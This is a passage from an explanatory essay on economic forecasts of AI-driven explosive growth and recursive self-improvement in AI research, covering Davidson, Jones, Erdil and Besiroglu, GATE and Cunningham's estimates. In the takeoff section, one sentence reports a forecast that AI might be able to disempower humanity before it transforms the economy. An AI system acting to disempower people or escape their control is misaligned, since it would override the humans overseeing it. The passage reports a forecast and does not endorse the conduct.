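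Population growth avoids this difficulty by supplying ever more researchers, but the United Nations expects it to slow this century, so Davidson thought economic growth would probably slow without a breakthrough in AI. The knife-edge problem also made him less willing to treat the growth of the past 150 years as a permanent pattern, which made acceleration more plausible as well.

### Infinite output and growth without precedent

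Many of the models behind Davidson's forecast end in infinite output, which is impossible. The economist Robert Solow had joked that it is one thing to say a quantity will eventually pass any limit, and another to say it will do so before Christmas. Davidson answered that scientists often use theories that work only within certain bounds. Newton's mechanics, for example, fails near the speed of light but still predicts the path of a cricket ball. Physical limits would eventually stop the feedback between output and technology, but the economy might grow explosively before it reached them. In some models, growth passes 30 per cent without output ever becoming infinite.

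This answers the logical objection, but it doesn't show how fast the economy could grow. A model that must fail before growth becomes infinite could fail when growth reaches 10 per cent a year or 300 per cent.

The other common objection was that growth anywhere near 30 per cent a year had never happened. China's output grew by an average of 9.5 per cent a year between 1979 and 2018, largely by adopting technology that richer countries already had. Davidson replied that the same reasoning would have led someone in 1750, who had never seen growth above 0.3 per cent, to wrongly rule out 3 per cent.

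He also pointed out that some businesses grow by 30 per cent a year and that bacteria can double in ten minutes. These examples show that no general law forbids fast growth in a complex system, but they are poor models of a whole economy. A business can hire workers and buy materials from the rest of the economy, and bacteria grow that fast only while somebody supplies the food.

### How Davidson reached his probabilities

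In the main text, Davidson put the chance of explosive growth by 2100 at more than 10 per cent. He got this figure by multiplying the chance that sufficiently advanced AI would arrive in time, which he put at over 30 per cent, by the chance that it would then cause explosive growth, which he put at over one third. In an appendix, he gives his best guess, about 30 per cent, and explains how he reached it.

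| Step | Probability |
|---|---|
| By 2080, AI can do any job that a top-quality worker could do remotely | 45 per cent |
| AI at that level tends to cause explosive growth | 80 per cent |
| No unforeseen obstacle prevents it | 75 per cent |

Together these give 27 per cent. Davidson also allowed a 2 per cent chance of explosive growth without such AI, perhaps through brain emulation or biotechnology, which adds about one percentage point. He chose 2080 because, in the models he studied, growth could take a few decades to reach 30 per cent after machines became able to replace people, though he thought it would probably take only years.

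His full forecast, in which he rounded each figure separately, was for world output per person:

| Growth before 2100 | Probability |
|---|---|
| Above 30 per cent a year for more than ten years | about 30 per cent |
| Above 5 per cent for more than twenty years, but never explosive | about 8 per cent |
| Average between 1.5 and 5 per cent | about 25 per cent |
| Average below 1.5 per cent | about 40 per cent |

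He warned that on another day he might have put the probability of explosive growth as low as 15 per cent or as high as 60. *The case for—and against—rapid AI-driven growth*, in the newsletter Understanding AI, later described his work as a "startling prediction" that growth could reach 30 per cent a year, but he considered growth below 1.5 per cent more likely.

The 45 per cent in the first row comes mostly from Cotra's method, which estimates when developers will be able to afford enough computing power to train human-level AI. Davidson gave this method 70 per cent weight, although he interpreted it more cautiously than she did, so his final figure is not an independent check on her dates. His economic research bears on the other two rows, which give a 60 per cent chance of explosive growth if the AI arrives in time.

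Davidson concluded that economics provided no good reason to dismiss Cotra's view, a weaker claim than that she was right. She had put the probability that AI would drive annual growth of 20 to 30 per cent by 2100 at about 80 per cent, and he put the probability of growth above 30 per cent at about 30 per cent. The gap is too wide for the slightly different thresholds to explain much of it.

### What the reviewers objected to

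Jones praised the balance of Davidson's work but thought annual growth of 30 per cent by 2100 very unlikely. He objected to comparing growth rates by their ratios. If ancient growth was 0.3 per cent a year, growth has risen tenfold. If it was 0.03 per cent, the rise is a hundredfold, and if it was zero, the ratio is infinite. By that logic, history would make growth of 300 per cent plausible too. Jones thought the record showed only that growth could rise by about 3 percentage points.

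Davidson accepted that the ratio was less reliable than he had suggested, and proposed counting only growth rates that had lasted for several doublings of output, so that the ancient rate would not be arbitrarily low. But he argued that an economist using Jones's method in 1600 would have noted that growth had risen by at most 0.3 percentage points and dismissed the idea of 3 per cent growth. This example shows that extrapolating differences can fail badly, though it does little to show that ratios are better. Without ratios, his own projected dates would have been much later.

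Jones then considered what growth of 30 per cent a year would mean. By his rounded figures, incomes would rise about a thousandfold in 25 years (about 700-fold without the rounding), whereas American incomes had risen over all of history to only a hundred times starvation level. Airports, vehicles and skills would become obsolete almost as soon as people had paid for them. Pilots, doctors and public-sector unions would try to stop the changes, as workers threatened by new technology already do at ordinary rates of growth.

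Davidson replied that much of humanity's early progress had gone into feeding more people instead of making each one richer. Ten years of 30 per cent growth would be more like the past century of 3 per cent growth. He also argued that large gains need not involve unfamiliar technology. If everyone consumed as much as a person who spends $1 million a year, average output would rise a hundredfold from its present $10,000, which would take 18 years at 30 per cent growth.

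Jones saw this as a different argument, about poor people and poor countries catching up. Most countries already fail to use the best existing technology, often because of corruption, conflict or insecure property rights, and he saw no account of how AI would solve those problems. Davidson answered that poor countries also lack skilled workers, which AI could supply, and that skilled migrants to such countries usually earn high salaries. This is a reasonable answer for services such as medicine and teaching. It works less well for the full range of things rich people buy, because some of them, such as land in the best locations, can't be copied for everyone.

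Davidson thought political resistance was likely to delay explosive growth but unlikely to block it permanently. If even one region let AI automate its economy, it would grow until the others copied it or until it produced most of the world's output. But that region would need materials and equipment that others might refuse to sell.

Jones's main objection was that tasks machines can't do would become bottlenecks. He calculated that if AI became infinitely productive at half of all tasks, income per person would rise by only 50 per cent. Davidson assumed that tasks could replace one another more easily, with an elasticity of substitution of two thirds, and got a fourfold rise. Even a fourfold rise equals little more than five years of growth at 30 per cent. By Davidson's formula, AI would have to take over almost three quarters of tasks to support ten such years, if nothing else in the economy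 improved.

By the end of the exchange, Jones said explosive growth seemed more plausible if it lasted for a limited period, such as a decade, and Davidson agreed that it became less plausible the longer it went on. Davidson's 30 per cent probability was only for explosive growth lasting more than ten years, so the two men were closer than their opening positions suggest. They still disagreed about whether AI could remove one bottleneck after another quickly enough.

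Anton Korinek, another reviewer, suggested that AI systems might have their own economy, growing by 30 per cent a year while the human economy did not. Davidson thought that output including what AIs and robots consume could plausibly grow at that rate for longer than human output could. This distinction makes the forecast harder to judge, because observers could agree on everything that happened and still disagree about whether world product should include goods that machines produce for one another.

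*The limits to explosive growth*, a later critique published by the Foundation for American Innovation, judged Davidson's work useful as a thought experiment but limited in its methods.

### Copyable minds and ten thousand years of growth

In the summer of 2021, Karnofsky published essays on Cold Takes that explained two of the main ideas to readers with no background in economics. In *The Duplicator* he imagined a machine that could instantly copy a person, including their memories and skills. Extra output could then support extra people again, and the copies could start work at once without having to grow up first. Karnofsky expected such a machine to cause explosive economic growth. The machine stood for digital minds, such as Hanson's emulations, and for AI able to do everything a person does.

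The economy's growth rate would depend on the cost of each copy, including the equipment it needs. Suppose a society spends a quarter of its output on copies, and each one costs as much as a worker produces in two years. The workforce then grows by 12.5 per cent a year. For growth to reach 30 per cent without better technology, the cost would have to fall to about ten months' output. With AI, copying the software is nearly free, but each working copy needs chips and electricity. The thought experiment therefore shows how growth could accelerate, but not that it would pass Davidson's threshold.

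In *This Can't Go On*, Karnofsky addressed people who regard growth of 2 per cent a year as normal. If it continued for another 8,200 years, the economy would be about 3 × 10⁷⁰ times its present size. The galaxy probably has fewer than 10⁷⁰ atoms, so each atom would have to support several economies as large as today's. Farming began more than 8,200 years ago, so growth at the modern rate can only be a brief episode in human history. Karnofsky thought it might end in stagnation, explosion or collapse.

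The calculation is hard to dispute unless people could keep finding more value in the same amount of matter. But it has very little bearing on this century. Eighty more years of 2 per cent growth would make the economy about five times as large, which no physical law rules out. The argument also gives no reason to expect an explosion rather than the slowdown Davidson thought more likely.

Even a century of ordinary growth would require large changes, though. The Foundation for American Innovation quotes the historian Ian Morris, who pointed out that growing 3.5 per cent a year for a century would make the world economy about thirty times larger. He argued that the world lacks the resources to make thirty times as much of what it makes now, so most of that growth would have to come from producing different things.

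## Bottlenecks and limits as objections to explosive growth

Davidson and his reviewer Benjamin Jones never agreed on whether AI could remove one bottleneck after another quickly enough. Most later economic criticism is about the same question, and simple arithmetic shows why it is hard to settle.

### What automating part of the economy can add

Suppose machines do half of the economy's tasks and people do the other half, and the two halves combine with an elasticity of substitution of 0.5. If X is the output of the machine tasks and Z the output of the human ones, total output is

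Y = 1 / (0.5/X + 0.5/Z)

When X and Z are both 1, Y is 1. Y rises to 1.82 if machines become ten times as productive, and to 1.98 if they become a hundred times as productive. Y can never pass 2, however productive the machines are. If machines do nine tenths of the tasks, the weights become 0.9 and 0.1, and the ceiling is 10.

These ceilings assume that the output of the human tasks stays the same, but people who lose their old work can move to the tasks that remain. *Explosive Growth from AI Automation* (Erdil and Besiroglu, 2023) allows for this. If machines do nine tenths of the tasks and all other workers and equipment move into the last tenth, that tenth gets ten times as many inputs, and total output rises a hundredfold. Charles Jones and Christopher Tonetti, economists at Stanford, assume that no one moves and use a lower elasticity of 0.3. The table shows the largest possible rise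 in output under each combination of these assumptions.

| Share of tasks automated | Elasticity 0.5, inputs stay | Elasticity 0.5, inputs move | Elasticity 0.3, inputs stay | Elasticity 0.3, inputs move |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Half | 2-fold | 4-fold | 1.3-fold | 2.7-fold |
| Nine tenths | 10-fold | 100-fold | 2.7-fold | 27-fold |
| 99 per cent | 100-fold | 10,000-fold | 7-fold | 720-fold |

The truth is probably somewhere in between, since a redundant programmer can't become an electrician overnight. Workers can shift more easily between tasks within a single job. In *O-Ring Automation*, Gans and Goldfarb (2026) model workers who concentrate on their remaining tasks once machines take over the others, and find that labour income can rise as a result.

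Jones and Tonetti calculate that if AI became infinitely productive at all cognitive work, which they take to be a third of GDP, output would rise by just under a fifth. If every displaced office worker moved into a remaining job and did it as well as the people already there, the same formula would give a rise of nearly half.

The ceiling limits how much output can rise but does not determine how fast it rises. Even a large rise produces explosive growth only if it happens quickly. A tenfold rise over ten years is growth of 26 per cent a year, but over fifty years it is less than 5 per cent a year.

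### Why the last tasks matter most

If machines do every task, output has no ceiling and grows in proportion to the stock of machines, as in the earlier models of machine workers. Jones and Tonetti compare this with an economy in which people must always do 5 per cent of the tasks. Unlimited productivity in the other 95 per cent raises output only about 3.6-fold. After that, the economy grows only as fast as people improve at their remaining tasks, which Jones and Tonetti assume is 0.5 per cent a year.

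Most of the gain therefore comes from automating the last tasks. Suppose the elasticity is 0.5, displaced workers do not move into the remaining tasks, and machines take over one percentage point of all tasks each year. Output doubles in the first fifty years, but it rises tenfold in the nine years it takes automation to go from 90 to 99 per cent of tasks, or 29 per cent a year. Erdil and Besiroglu use this pattern to argue that even slow automation would probably end in explosive growth.

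But in the model of Aghion and colleagues, growth stays steady because machines take over a fixed fraction of the *remaining* tasks each year. Jones and Tonetti's estimates for American private business look more like this:

| Year | Tasks automated (per cent) | Tasks remaining (per cent) |
|---|---|---|
| 1950 | 33 | 67 |
| 1975 | 55 | 45 |
| 2000 | 72 | 28 |
| 2023 | 81 | 19 |

The share of tasks done by people shrank by 1.6 to 1.9 per cent a year in each period. At the most recent pace, people would still be doing 5 per cent of the tasks in about 2100.

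These figures are weaker evidence than they look. Jones and Tonetti got them by asking ChatGPT to list tasks and estimate how far firms had automated each one, and they call the measurement "heroic". They also estimate that machines have improved at least 3.6 percentage points a year faster than people, but that minimum falls to 0.1 points when they halve the rate of automation.

### Three routes to explosive growth

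Erdil and Besiroglu, then both at the research group Epoch AI, reviewed the arguments on each side in 2023. They kept Davidson's threshold for explosive growth but required only a single year above it.

Their main argument is that AI workers would bring back increasing returns. In the American data of Bloom and colleagues, technology grows by about 0.32 per cent for every 1 per cent growth in research effort. If machines do all the work, output depends on technology and on capital raised to some power β. Growth then accelerates whenever

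β + 0.32 > 1

so β need only exceed 0.68. If a second copy of every factory and machine worker would double output, β is 1, which leaves a wide margin.

They also show that explosive growth might not need better technology at all, because reinvestment could multiply the workers themselves. If s is the share of output that people save, growth passes 30 per cent when a digital worker costs no more than

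$150,000 × s^(10/7)

They estimate the cost of a digital worker at $15,000, based on the price of computing hardware and a guess that the human brain does 10¹⁵ calculations a second. At that cost, a saving rate of 20 per cent is enough. But if the brain does ten times as many calculations, which is within the range of expert estimates, people would have to save everything they produced. The $15,000 also leaves out robots. An industrial robot costs about $100,000, and if every digital worker needed one, the required saving rate would be over 80 per cent. Cheaper hardware would lower the cost of computing, but not necessarily the cost of robots.

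The remaining argument is that the hundredfold rise from automating nine tenths of tasks could produce a burst of explosive growth even if people kept some essential jobs. Erdil and Besiroglu rely on this argument least. It assumes unlimited machine labour, but they thought the world's computing hardware at the time could run at most 100 million simulated workers.

### The objections they reviewed

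Erdil and Besiroglu judged how likely each of nine objections was to prevent explosive growth. The last column shows whether each objection is mainly to the size, the speed or the possibility of acceleration.

| Objection | Main reply | Likely to prevent it? | What it disputes |
|---|---|---|---|
| Governments restrict AI | The gains are too tempting, and AI gets cheaper to train | Unlikely | Speed |
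| Land, energy or capital runs short | Output could grow about a hundredfold first | Unlikely | Size, and speed for capital |
| Automation takes decades | The last tasks would still bring a surge | Unlikely | Speed |
| Unreliable AI needs human supervision | People would have to keep a large share of tasks | Unlikely | Size |
| Statistics miss the gains | Statistical agencies would adapt | Unlikely | Measured size |
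| Research becomes too hard | Digital workers could multiply without new ideas | Very unlikely | Possibility |
| People prefer human work | Output could still rise at least eightfold | Very unlikely | Size |
| Earlier inventions didn't speed up growth | None of them made labour accumulable | Very unlikely | Possibility |
| Physics sets limits | The limits are too distant to matter this century | Very unlikely | Size |

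Erdil and Besiroglu's historical evidence on regulation is thin. From the 1780s to the 1840s, Britain banned skilled workers from emigrating and firms from exporting key machines, but people smuggled both out. This shows how hard it is to keep a technology from foreigners who want it, but it is weaker evidence of whether a country will restrict a technology at home, as many have done with nuclear power. Erdil and Besiroglu think AI will be more like nuclear weapons than nuclear power, because governments will fear falling behind their rivals.

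The case that natural resources would not soon limit growth is stronger. Only about 1.5 million of the Earth's 100 million square kilometres of habitable land are built up, and sunlight supplies about a thousand times the energy that people use. Even if output needed land in fixed proportion, it could grow by 30 per cent a year for about 16 years before the habitable land ran out.

The time needed to build enough machines might slow growth. Explosive growth would need investment to expand twice as fast as China's economy did in its best years, when it grew by about 15 per cent a year. Erdil and Besiroglu think AI could help build the machines, and find that delays of a few years lower growth only slightly in their model.

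They use the same pessimistic numbers for human supervision and for the preference for human work. If people keep a quarter of all tasks and the elasticity is one third, output rises eightfold. They say this could plausibly prevent explosive growth in the case of supervision, but might still allow it in the case of the preference for human work. Both can be true, because an eightfold rise averages at least 30 per cent a year only if it takes no more than about eight years.

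Nine objections that are each unlikely to succeed can still add up to a serious doubt. If "unlikely" means a 15 per cent chance, "very unlikely" means 5 per cent, and the nine are independent, there is only a 36 per cent chance that none of them prevents explosive growth. Erdil and Besiroglu point out that the objections are correlated, since AI capable enough to get around one bottleneck would probably get around others, and this raises the chance that none of them prevents it.

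They conclude that explosive growth this century is about as likely as not if AI can do nearly all human work, and they call any probability below 20 per cent unreasonably low. But their introduction gives roughly even odds that such AI will arrive *and* cause explosive growth. The two estimates are consistent only if such AI is almost certain to arrive.

### Hammond on returns to capital

Samuel Hammond, an economist at the Foundation for American Innovation, objected in November 2023 to the growth models themselves. In these models, once AI replaces labour, output depends on capital and technology. If technology doesn't improve, growth fades when the exponent on capital is slightly below 1 and goes to infinity when it is slightly above 1. Hammond called the forecasts a "trivial consequence" of this knife-edge.

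Erdil and Besiroglu answer that research widens the knife-edge condition for explosive growth into a range of β values, from 0.68 upwards. Hammond expected the return on research to fall towards zero as AI researchers multiplied, unless there was a major breakthrough. If it fell from 0.32 to 0.1, β would have to be above 0.9.

Still, growth can take a long time to fade. Suppose research adds nothing and β is 0.95. Ignoring wear and tear, an economy growing by 30 per cent a year would still be growing by almost 27 per cent after its capital had increased tenfold. If β were 0.8, it would be growing by 19 per cent. The knife-edge condition therefore matters a great deal for whether explosive growth can last for ever, but much less for whether it can last ten years.

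Hammond also argued that increasing returns in one firm need not add up to increasing returns for the whole economy. A pizzeria can reinvest its profits in making pizza more efficiently, but people eventually tire of pizza and want hamburgers, and what the pizzeria has learned may not help it make them. This is a good objection to treating all ideas as one stock. It is weaker against AI that can research any product, and it doesn't apply to growth that comes only from adding digital workers.

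His other main point was that people have to want what the machines produce. A rich man can own far more cars than he has time to drive. If the owners of capital spent all their income on more capital, production would outrun consumption and profits would collapse. Responding to a similar argument, Erdil and Besiroglu say that energy use, chip production and military strength might grow explosively even if human tastes held down the value of output. Their reply addresses worries about what AI could do, but it largely concedes that limited demand could prevent explosive GDP growth.

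Hammond expected AI to speed up growth, perhaps dramatically, before the economy settled down, but he struggled to imagine growth of 30 per cent "on a sustained basis". Erdil and Besiroglu's definition of explosive growth requires only one year above that rate, so a short burst could meet it without contradicting him.

### Acemoglu and Clancy

In *The Simple Macroeconomics of AI* (2024), Daron Acemoglu asked the narrower question of how much productivity would rise over ten years from the tasks that AI could do profitably. He multiplied those tasks' share of the economy, a little under 5 per cent, by an average cost saving of about 14 per cent. This gave a total gain of about 0.7 per cent over the decade, or less than 0.1 percentage points a year.

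According to Jones and Tonetti, Philippe Aghion and Simon Bunel questioned some of Acemoglu's choices of data and estimated a gain of 0.7 points a year. The two estimates differ on the size of the gain over one decade, and neither covers what would happen if AI could do most work. The best reply to Acemoglu is that the list of profitable tasks will grow as AI gets better and cheaper, so a short list in 2024 is a poor guide to later decades.

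In a 2023 Asterisk debate with Besiroglu, Matt Clancy, an economist who studies innovation, took the sceptical side and compared AI with electricity and computers. The comparison is a reason to think acceleration is impossible, or at least improbable. In their review, Erdil and Besiroglu accept it for most inventions, including fusion power, but make an exception for AI because it could allow labour to be accumulated. The exception is convincing for AI that can do almost everything. An AI that did half of all tasks would be much more like the earlier inventions, so Clancy's comparison would still be useful.

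### How slowly growth might explode

Most of the recent work on bottlenecks accepts that growth could explode but argues that this would take a long time. Charles Jones calls the tasks that hold back the rest "weak links". His example is the self-driving car, which is still spreading more than twenty years after robot cars completed a desert race organised by DARPA, the American defence research agency. *Why Economists and AI optimists talk past each other* (Coey, 2026) attributes much of the gap between economists' forecasts and those of AI company heads to their views on bottlenecks.

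Jones and Tonetti simulate two futures in which machines automate both production and research. If automation continues as it has in American business, growth in income per person rises from 2 per cent a year to only 2.5 per cent by 2075. The results look the same for 75 years whether or not machines ever take over the last tasks. If all machines improve as fast as those in the computer industry, growth approaches 10 per cent by 2040, and income becomes infinite before 2060 unless some tasks always need people. In slides from May 2026, Jones put growth in 2040 at 13 per cent in the faster case.

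The faster simulation already seems to predict rapid growth too early. Its growth in income per person starts at 4.2 per cent in 2020, while the IMF expected *total* American output to grow by only 2.3 per cent in 2026. The rapid growth could still come later, but so far the slower simulation is closer to the record.

Bayesian Investor's *Weak links and limits to economic growth* (2026) expects faster growth, reaching at least 30 per cent by 2040. The post argues that AI which can transfer what it learns between tasks has broken the old pattern of automation, and that Jones and Tonetti's data end too early to show this. It predicts general-purpose robots by about 2030, after which energy and other materials would limit growth instead of human labour. The criticism of the data is fair, but the robot forecast is less secure because it partly relies on AI's rapid progress at cognitive tasks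 carrying over to physical ones.

It is also hard to show that any task will hold growth back permanently. *Moravec's Paradox and Restrepo's Model* (2025) treats physical work as the lasting obstacle. In its model, a large but finite cost of automating a task can keep people employed while computing power is limited. If computing power grows without limit, at least one essential physical task must be infinitely costly to automate for physical work to remain an obstacle.

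*Some Simple Economics of AGI* (2026) proposes a different last task, checking the machines' work, and argues that it would prevent a singularity even if AI did the other 99 per cent of tasks. This bottleneck might well rule out infinite output. But with an elasticity of 0.5, automating 99 per cent of tasks still allows output to rise at least a hundredfold, which would be explosive if it took less than about 18 years. A singularity may also be possible despite bottlenecks. *Bridging Distant Ideas* (2026) describes a model by Davidson and colleagues in which one remains possible if automation advances fast enough.

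AI could become dangerous quickly even if growth were slow. Jones points out that damaging one weak link can do great harm, so somebody could use AI to attack the financial system long before AI had made most people much richer.

### Epoch AI's GATE model

In 2025 Epoch AI published GATE, short for Growth and AI Transition Endogenous model, which Erdil and Besiroglu helped to build. It connects three things that economists had usually studied separately:

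- Spending on chips and research increases the computing power available for AI, after allowing for better algorithms.
- More computing power lets AI do a larger share of tasks, and enough of it lets AI do all of them.
- Automation raises output, which pays for more investment, although expanding too quickly costs extra.

GATE answers the objection about speed. In GATE, output and investment grow together, so investors who expect a large payoff from automating the last tasks have a reason to spend heavily before AI can do them. In Jones and Tonetti's simulations, by contrast, the economy invests a fixed share of its output in capital.

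GATE's weakest assumption is that some finite amount of computing power, which users of the model can set, is enough to automate every task. If automating the last tasks depends instead on better robots, slow experiments or legal permission, extra chips might do little to speed it up. GATE can therefore show how quickly growth would follow if computing power were the main obstacle, but it can't show whether computing power is the main obstacle.

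Comparisons with other forecasts also need care. AI Frontiers' *The Quadrillion-Dollar Disagreement on AI and the Economy* puts estimates from Acemoglu and Epoch AI on one chart of American GDP, although Epoch AI's estimate is for gross world product. The two estimates also assume different AI capabilities, so much of the gap between them comes from those assumptions rather than from the economics.

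## Feedback within AI research as a separate route to acceleration

Most of the models of explosive growth in earlier sections require the whole economy to take part, because extra output has to pay for extra machines or people. A smaller loop could run inside AI laboratories. *What if automating AI R&D triggers an intelligence explosion?* (2026) describes how AI systems that are good at research in effect enlarge the research workforce, which then builds better AI systems. Good and Yudkowsky had reasoned this way decades earlier, but without figures for how much more research effort improves AI. Since 2023 economists and forecasters have tried to estimate them.

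### From a fifth of tasks to all of them

In *What a Compute-Centric Framework Says About Takeoff Speeds*, Davidson (2023) asked how long it would take to go from AI that could do 20 per cent of cognitive tasks, weighted by their economic value in 2020, to AI that could do all of them. AI counts as able to do a task if firms could profitably automate it after less than a year of adjustment, and if enough chips exist to replace everyone doing it. At the 20 per cent mark, AI could add about $10 trillion a year to world output. Davidson considered measuring takeoff by GDP growth but thought bottlenecks might delay AI's effect on output or keep it small.

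In his model, what AI can do depends on effective compute, the amount of calculation in the largest training run, adjusted for the quality of the algorithms:

effective compute = software × calculations per dollar × dollars spent

Doubling software efficiency increases effective compute as much as doubling the number of chips. Davidson guessed that AI able to do every task would need 10,000 times as much effective compute as AI able to do a fifth of them, but his evidence was weak. OpenAI's GPT-3 took about 300 times as much computing to train as GPT-2, and he thought two more jumps of that size might be enough to get from a fifth of tasks to all of them, a 90,000-fold increase. A comparison of brain size with intelligence suggested only about 100-fold. He considered anything from 10-fold to 100-million-fold plausible.

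If effective compute grows about threefold a year, a 10,000-fold gap takes eight years to cross. Davidson then added more detail in stages:

| Estimate | Years from 20 to 100 per cent of tasks |
|---|---|
| Simple calculation, with no help from AI | 8 |
| Full model, with no help from AI | 12 |
| Full model, with AI speeding up research and the economy | 5 |
| Median of many runs with varied assumptions | 3 |

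In the last set of runs, a tenth of the takeoffs lasted less than 0.8 years and a tenth lasted more than 12.5. The median is below five years partly because AI research may be easier to automate than other work, so that research may already be speeding up when AI reaches the 20 per cent mark.

The model combines Christiano's continuity with the growth models of Davidson's 2021 report. Abilities rise smoothly with effective compute, and each newly automated task speeds up research on software and chips or raises the output that pays for training. In a companion post, *What a compute-centric framework says about AI takeoff*, Davidson still gave about a 15 per cent chance that even a continuous takeoff would last less than a year. The gap in effective compute between Christiano's weaker AI and the strongest gives a rough idea of how much time would separate them. Developers could cross a 100-fold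 gap in two or three years without any help from AI, largely by devoting more of the world's chips to a single training run.

Davidson expected the economy to change more slowly than AI's abilities. If AI did what people intended, he thought firms would take about ten years to go from using it for 20 per cent of tasks to using it for more than 95 per cent. He also gave roughly a 15 per cent chance that AI would be able to disempower humanity before it added $3 trillion a year to world output, which is about 3 per cent of the total, or one ordinary year's growth. This estimate quantifies Kokotajlo's worry about losing control first, though Davidson said his probabilities were not robust. His model also leaves out training data and the delay between building an AI system and using it.

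### The condition for acceleration

The loop inside AI research leads back to the equation for hyperbolic growth. Suppose that AI does all the research on AI software and the number of chips stays the same. Let A be the efficiency of the software and C the total research done so far, with

A = C^r

The exponent r is the return to research: the number of times efficiency doubles when total research doubles. If doubling efficiency lets the same chips run twice as many AI researchers, the research done each year is proportional to A:

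dC/dt = s × A

Efficiency grows r times as fast as C, and C grows at the rate s × A / C. Since C equals A^(1/r),

growth rate of A = r × s × A^(1 − 1/r)

The growth exponent is therefore 1 − 1/r, so progress accelerates only if r is above 1, meaning that each doubling of research input yields more than one doubling of software efficiency. Bloom and colleagues' American data imply an r of about 0.32 for technology in general, so AI software would have to be much easier to improve than most technologies.

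Davidson thought that AI capable of every cognitive task would multiply the effort going into software research more than tenfold. If efficiency had been doubling about once a year, the first doubling after full automation might take five weeks. The table shows what would follow.

| r | Time for each doubling, compared with the last | Efficiency a year after automation |
|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | twice as long | 11 times higher |
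| 0.8 | 19 per cent longer | 78 times higher |
| 1 | the same | about 1,350 times higher |
| 1.25 | 13 per cent shorter | infinite after 39 weeks |
| 2 | 29 per cent shorter | infinite after 17 weeks |

The return to research, r, determines whether acceleration can sustain itself, but a large burst of progress needs only a big enough initial jump in effort. With an r of 0.8, progress slows from the first week, yet the year still brings as much improvement as six years at the old pace. Davidson and Houlden (2025), in *How quick and big would a software intelligence explosion be?*, modelled the return to research, the initial jump and the distance to the physical limits of efficient computing. They estimated a chance of about 60 per cent that such an explosion would fit more than three years of progress into one.

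The derivation makes acceleration look too easy because it treats research as pure thought. AI researchers also run experiments, which by one estimate took up about 90 per cent of the computing OpenAI used for research and development in 2024. If thinking and experiments each made up half of research input, in Cobb-Douglas form, doubling the number of AI researchers on a fixed supply of chips would multiply research input by only about 1.4. For the loop to accelerate progress, r would then have to exceed 2. One attempt to measure how well extra researchers can make up for scarce computing was inconclusive.

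### Estimates of the return

In 2023 Davidson put r at 1.25, using what he called a shaky estimate of research spending. Forethought's *Will AI R&D Automation Cause a Software Intelligence Explosion?*, which he wrote with Daniel Eth in 2025, compared the pace of software progress with the growth in the number of researchers and found that r was probably above 1.

Cunningham, Althoff and colleagues (2026), in *The Economics of Recursive Self-Improvement*, put the ratio of growth in software efficiency to growth in research input at about 1. Laboratory staff and the world's stock of AI chips had each been roughly tripling every year, and a 2024 study had found that the computing needed to reach a given level of ability fell by two thirds a year. Software efficiency and research input were therefore both tripling annually. Davidson had assumed that efficiency doubled only every two and a half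 years, about a quarter of that pace, but he had also assumed much slower growth in research spending, so his ratio was close to theirs.

An r of 1 is the threshold between acceleration and slowdown, and estimates of software progress differ widely. The last column below assumes that research input triples every year.

| What the estimate covers | Yearly gain in efficiency | Implied r |
|---|---|---|
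| Initial training of small models | 1.5-fold | 0.4 |
| Initial training of the largest models | 2.5-fold | 0.8 |
| Initial training, 2024 study | 3-fold | 1.0 |
| All stages of development | 3.5-fold | 1.1 |
| All stages, a higher estimate from 2026 | 10-fold | 2.1 |

The first two rows show another problem. If new algorithms help large training runs more than small ones, some of the apparent progress in software depends on having more chips. An AI workforce with a fixed supply of chips might then discover excellent algorithms but lack the computing power to use them.

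### Partial automation in several fields

AI can improve more than software. Davidson, Halperin and colleagues (2026), in *When Does Automating AI Research Produce Explosive Growth?*, modelled a network of research fields in which progress in one makes research in the others more productive. Higher output also pays for more research in every field. Growth becomes explosive if these feedback loops together outweigh the growing difficulty of finding ideas, even if no single loop is strong enough alone.

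A stripped-down version with only software and chips shows how. Say AI does all of the software research and 5 per cent of the chip research, and the AI workforce grows with both the efficiency of the software and the computing power a dollar buys. If the returns in the two fields are r and h, progress accelerates when

r + 0.05 × h > 1

In his 2023 report, Davidson estimated that computing power per dollar doubles about five times for each doubling of total spending on chip research. If h is 5, r only has to exceed 0.75. A small amount of automation in chip research can therefore make up for low returns to software research.

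In the simulation by Davidson and colleagues, fully automating software research and automating 5 per cent of research in other sectors leads to a singularity within six years. The scenario assumes full automation of software research, so the six-year figure is not an estimate of when that would happen.

### Whether the loop is strong enough now

Cunningham and colleagues asked how strong the loop is while people still do much of the research. They call an acceleration self-sustaining if progress keeps speeding up without any more people or chips. This is a stricter condition than Good's, since AI might be able to design its own successor and still find each successor harder to improve. In their model, progress accelerates when

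return to research × effect of better AI on research × effect of better software on AI > 1

They measured ability with the Epoch Capabilities Index, which combines a model's results on many tests into one score. Judging from past models, a 1 per cent rise in effective compute adds about 0.065 points, which makes the last factor 6.5 in the formula's units. With a return of 1, each extra point must then raise research effort by 1/6.5, or about 15 per cent. Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.8 scores one point more than Opus 4.7, so switching to it would have to make the company's research about 15 per cent more productive.

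Between February 2025 and the release of Opus 4.8, Anthropic's models gained 16 points. In a company survey, staff estimated that Claude made them about four times as productive. If that estimate was right, and if Claude gave them no advantage at the start, their productivity rose by about 9 per cent per point. Reaching the threshold would have required a nearly twelvefold speed-up. Cunningham and colleagues concluded that the loops are "not currently strong enough" to sustain themselves, though they seem to be getting stronger.

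That verdict is less certain than the gap between 9 and 15 per cent makes it look. If software efficiency grows tenfold a year, r is 2.1 and the threshold drops to about 7 per cent, which a fourfold speed-up would pass but a twofold speed-up, at 4 per cent a point, would not. The 9 per cent is also an average over the whole period. If the gain per point began at zero and rose steadily, the latest point would have added about 17 per cent. In support of the verdict, Cunningham and colleagues think the staff very likely overestimated their speed-up, and faster work on some tasks raises total research output by less than the speed-up on those tasks.

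Two of the nine economists, Tom Cunningham and Parker Whitfill, called the calibration "very loose" in a note published by METR (2026). They saw several reasons an acceleration might fade but did not find overwhelming evidence for any of them, so they could not rule out a long and rapid acceleration.

The feedback might weaken because AI may improve only some of the processes in a training run, and the others would then become bottlenecks like those in the wider economy. AI might also become much better at improving algorithms, where a computer can check the result, without becoming much better at most jobs. Cunningham and colleagues call this a narrow acceleration, and it need not show up in economic output. In a survey they cite, nine in ten of more than 5,000 executives said AI had not affected their firm's productivity or employment over the previous three years.

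### What the laboratories report

Outsiders cannot see most of the data needed to settle the matter. Anthropic's *When AI builds itself* is the company's account of how Claude's part in its research has grown. *RSI Is the New AGI*, an article from the education company DeepLearning.AI, summarises Anthropic's figures on code. Willison (2026), a software developer, used his weblog to reproduce a chart of OpenAI's spending. All the figures below are self-reported.

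| Measure | Reported change | Company |
|---|---|---|
| Share of code written by Claude | from under 5 to 80 per cent | Anthropic |
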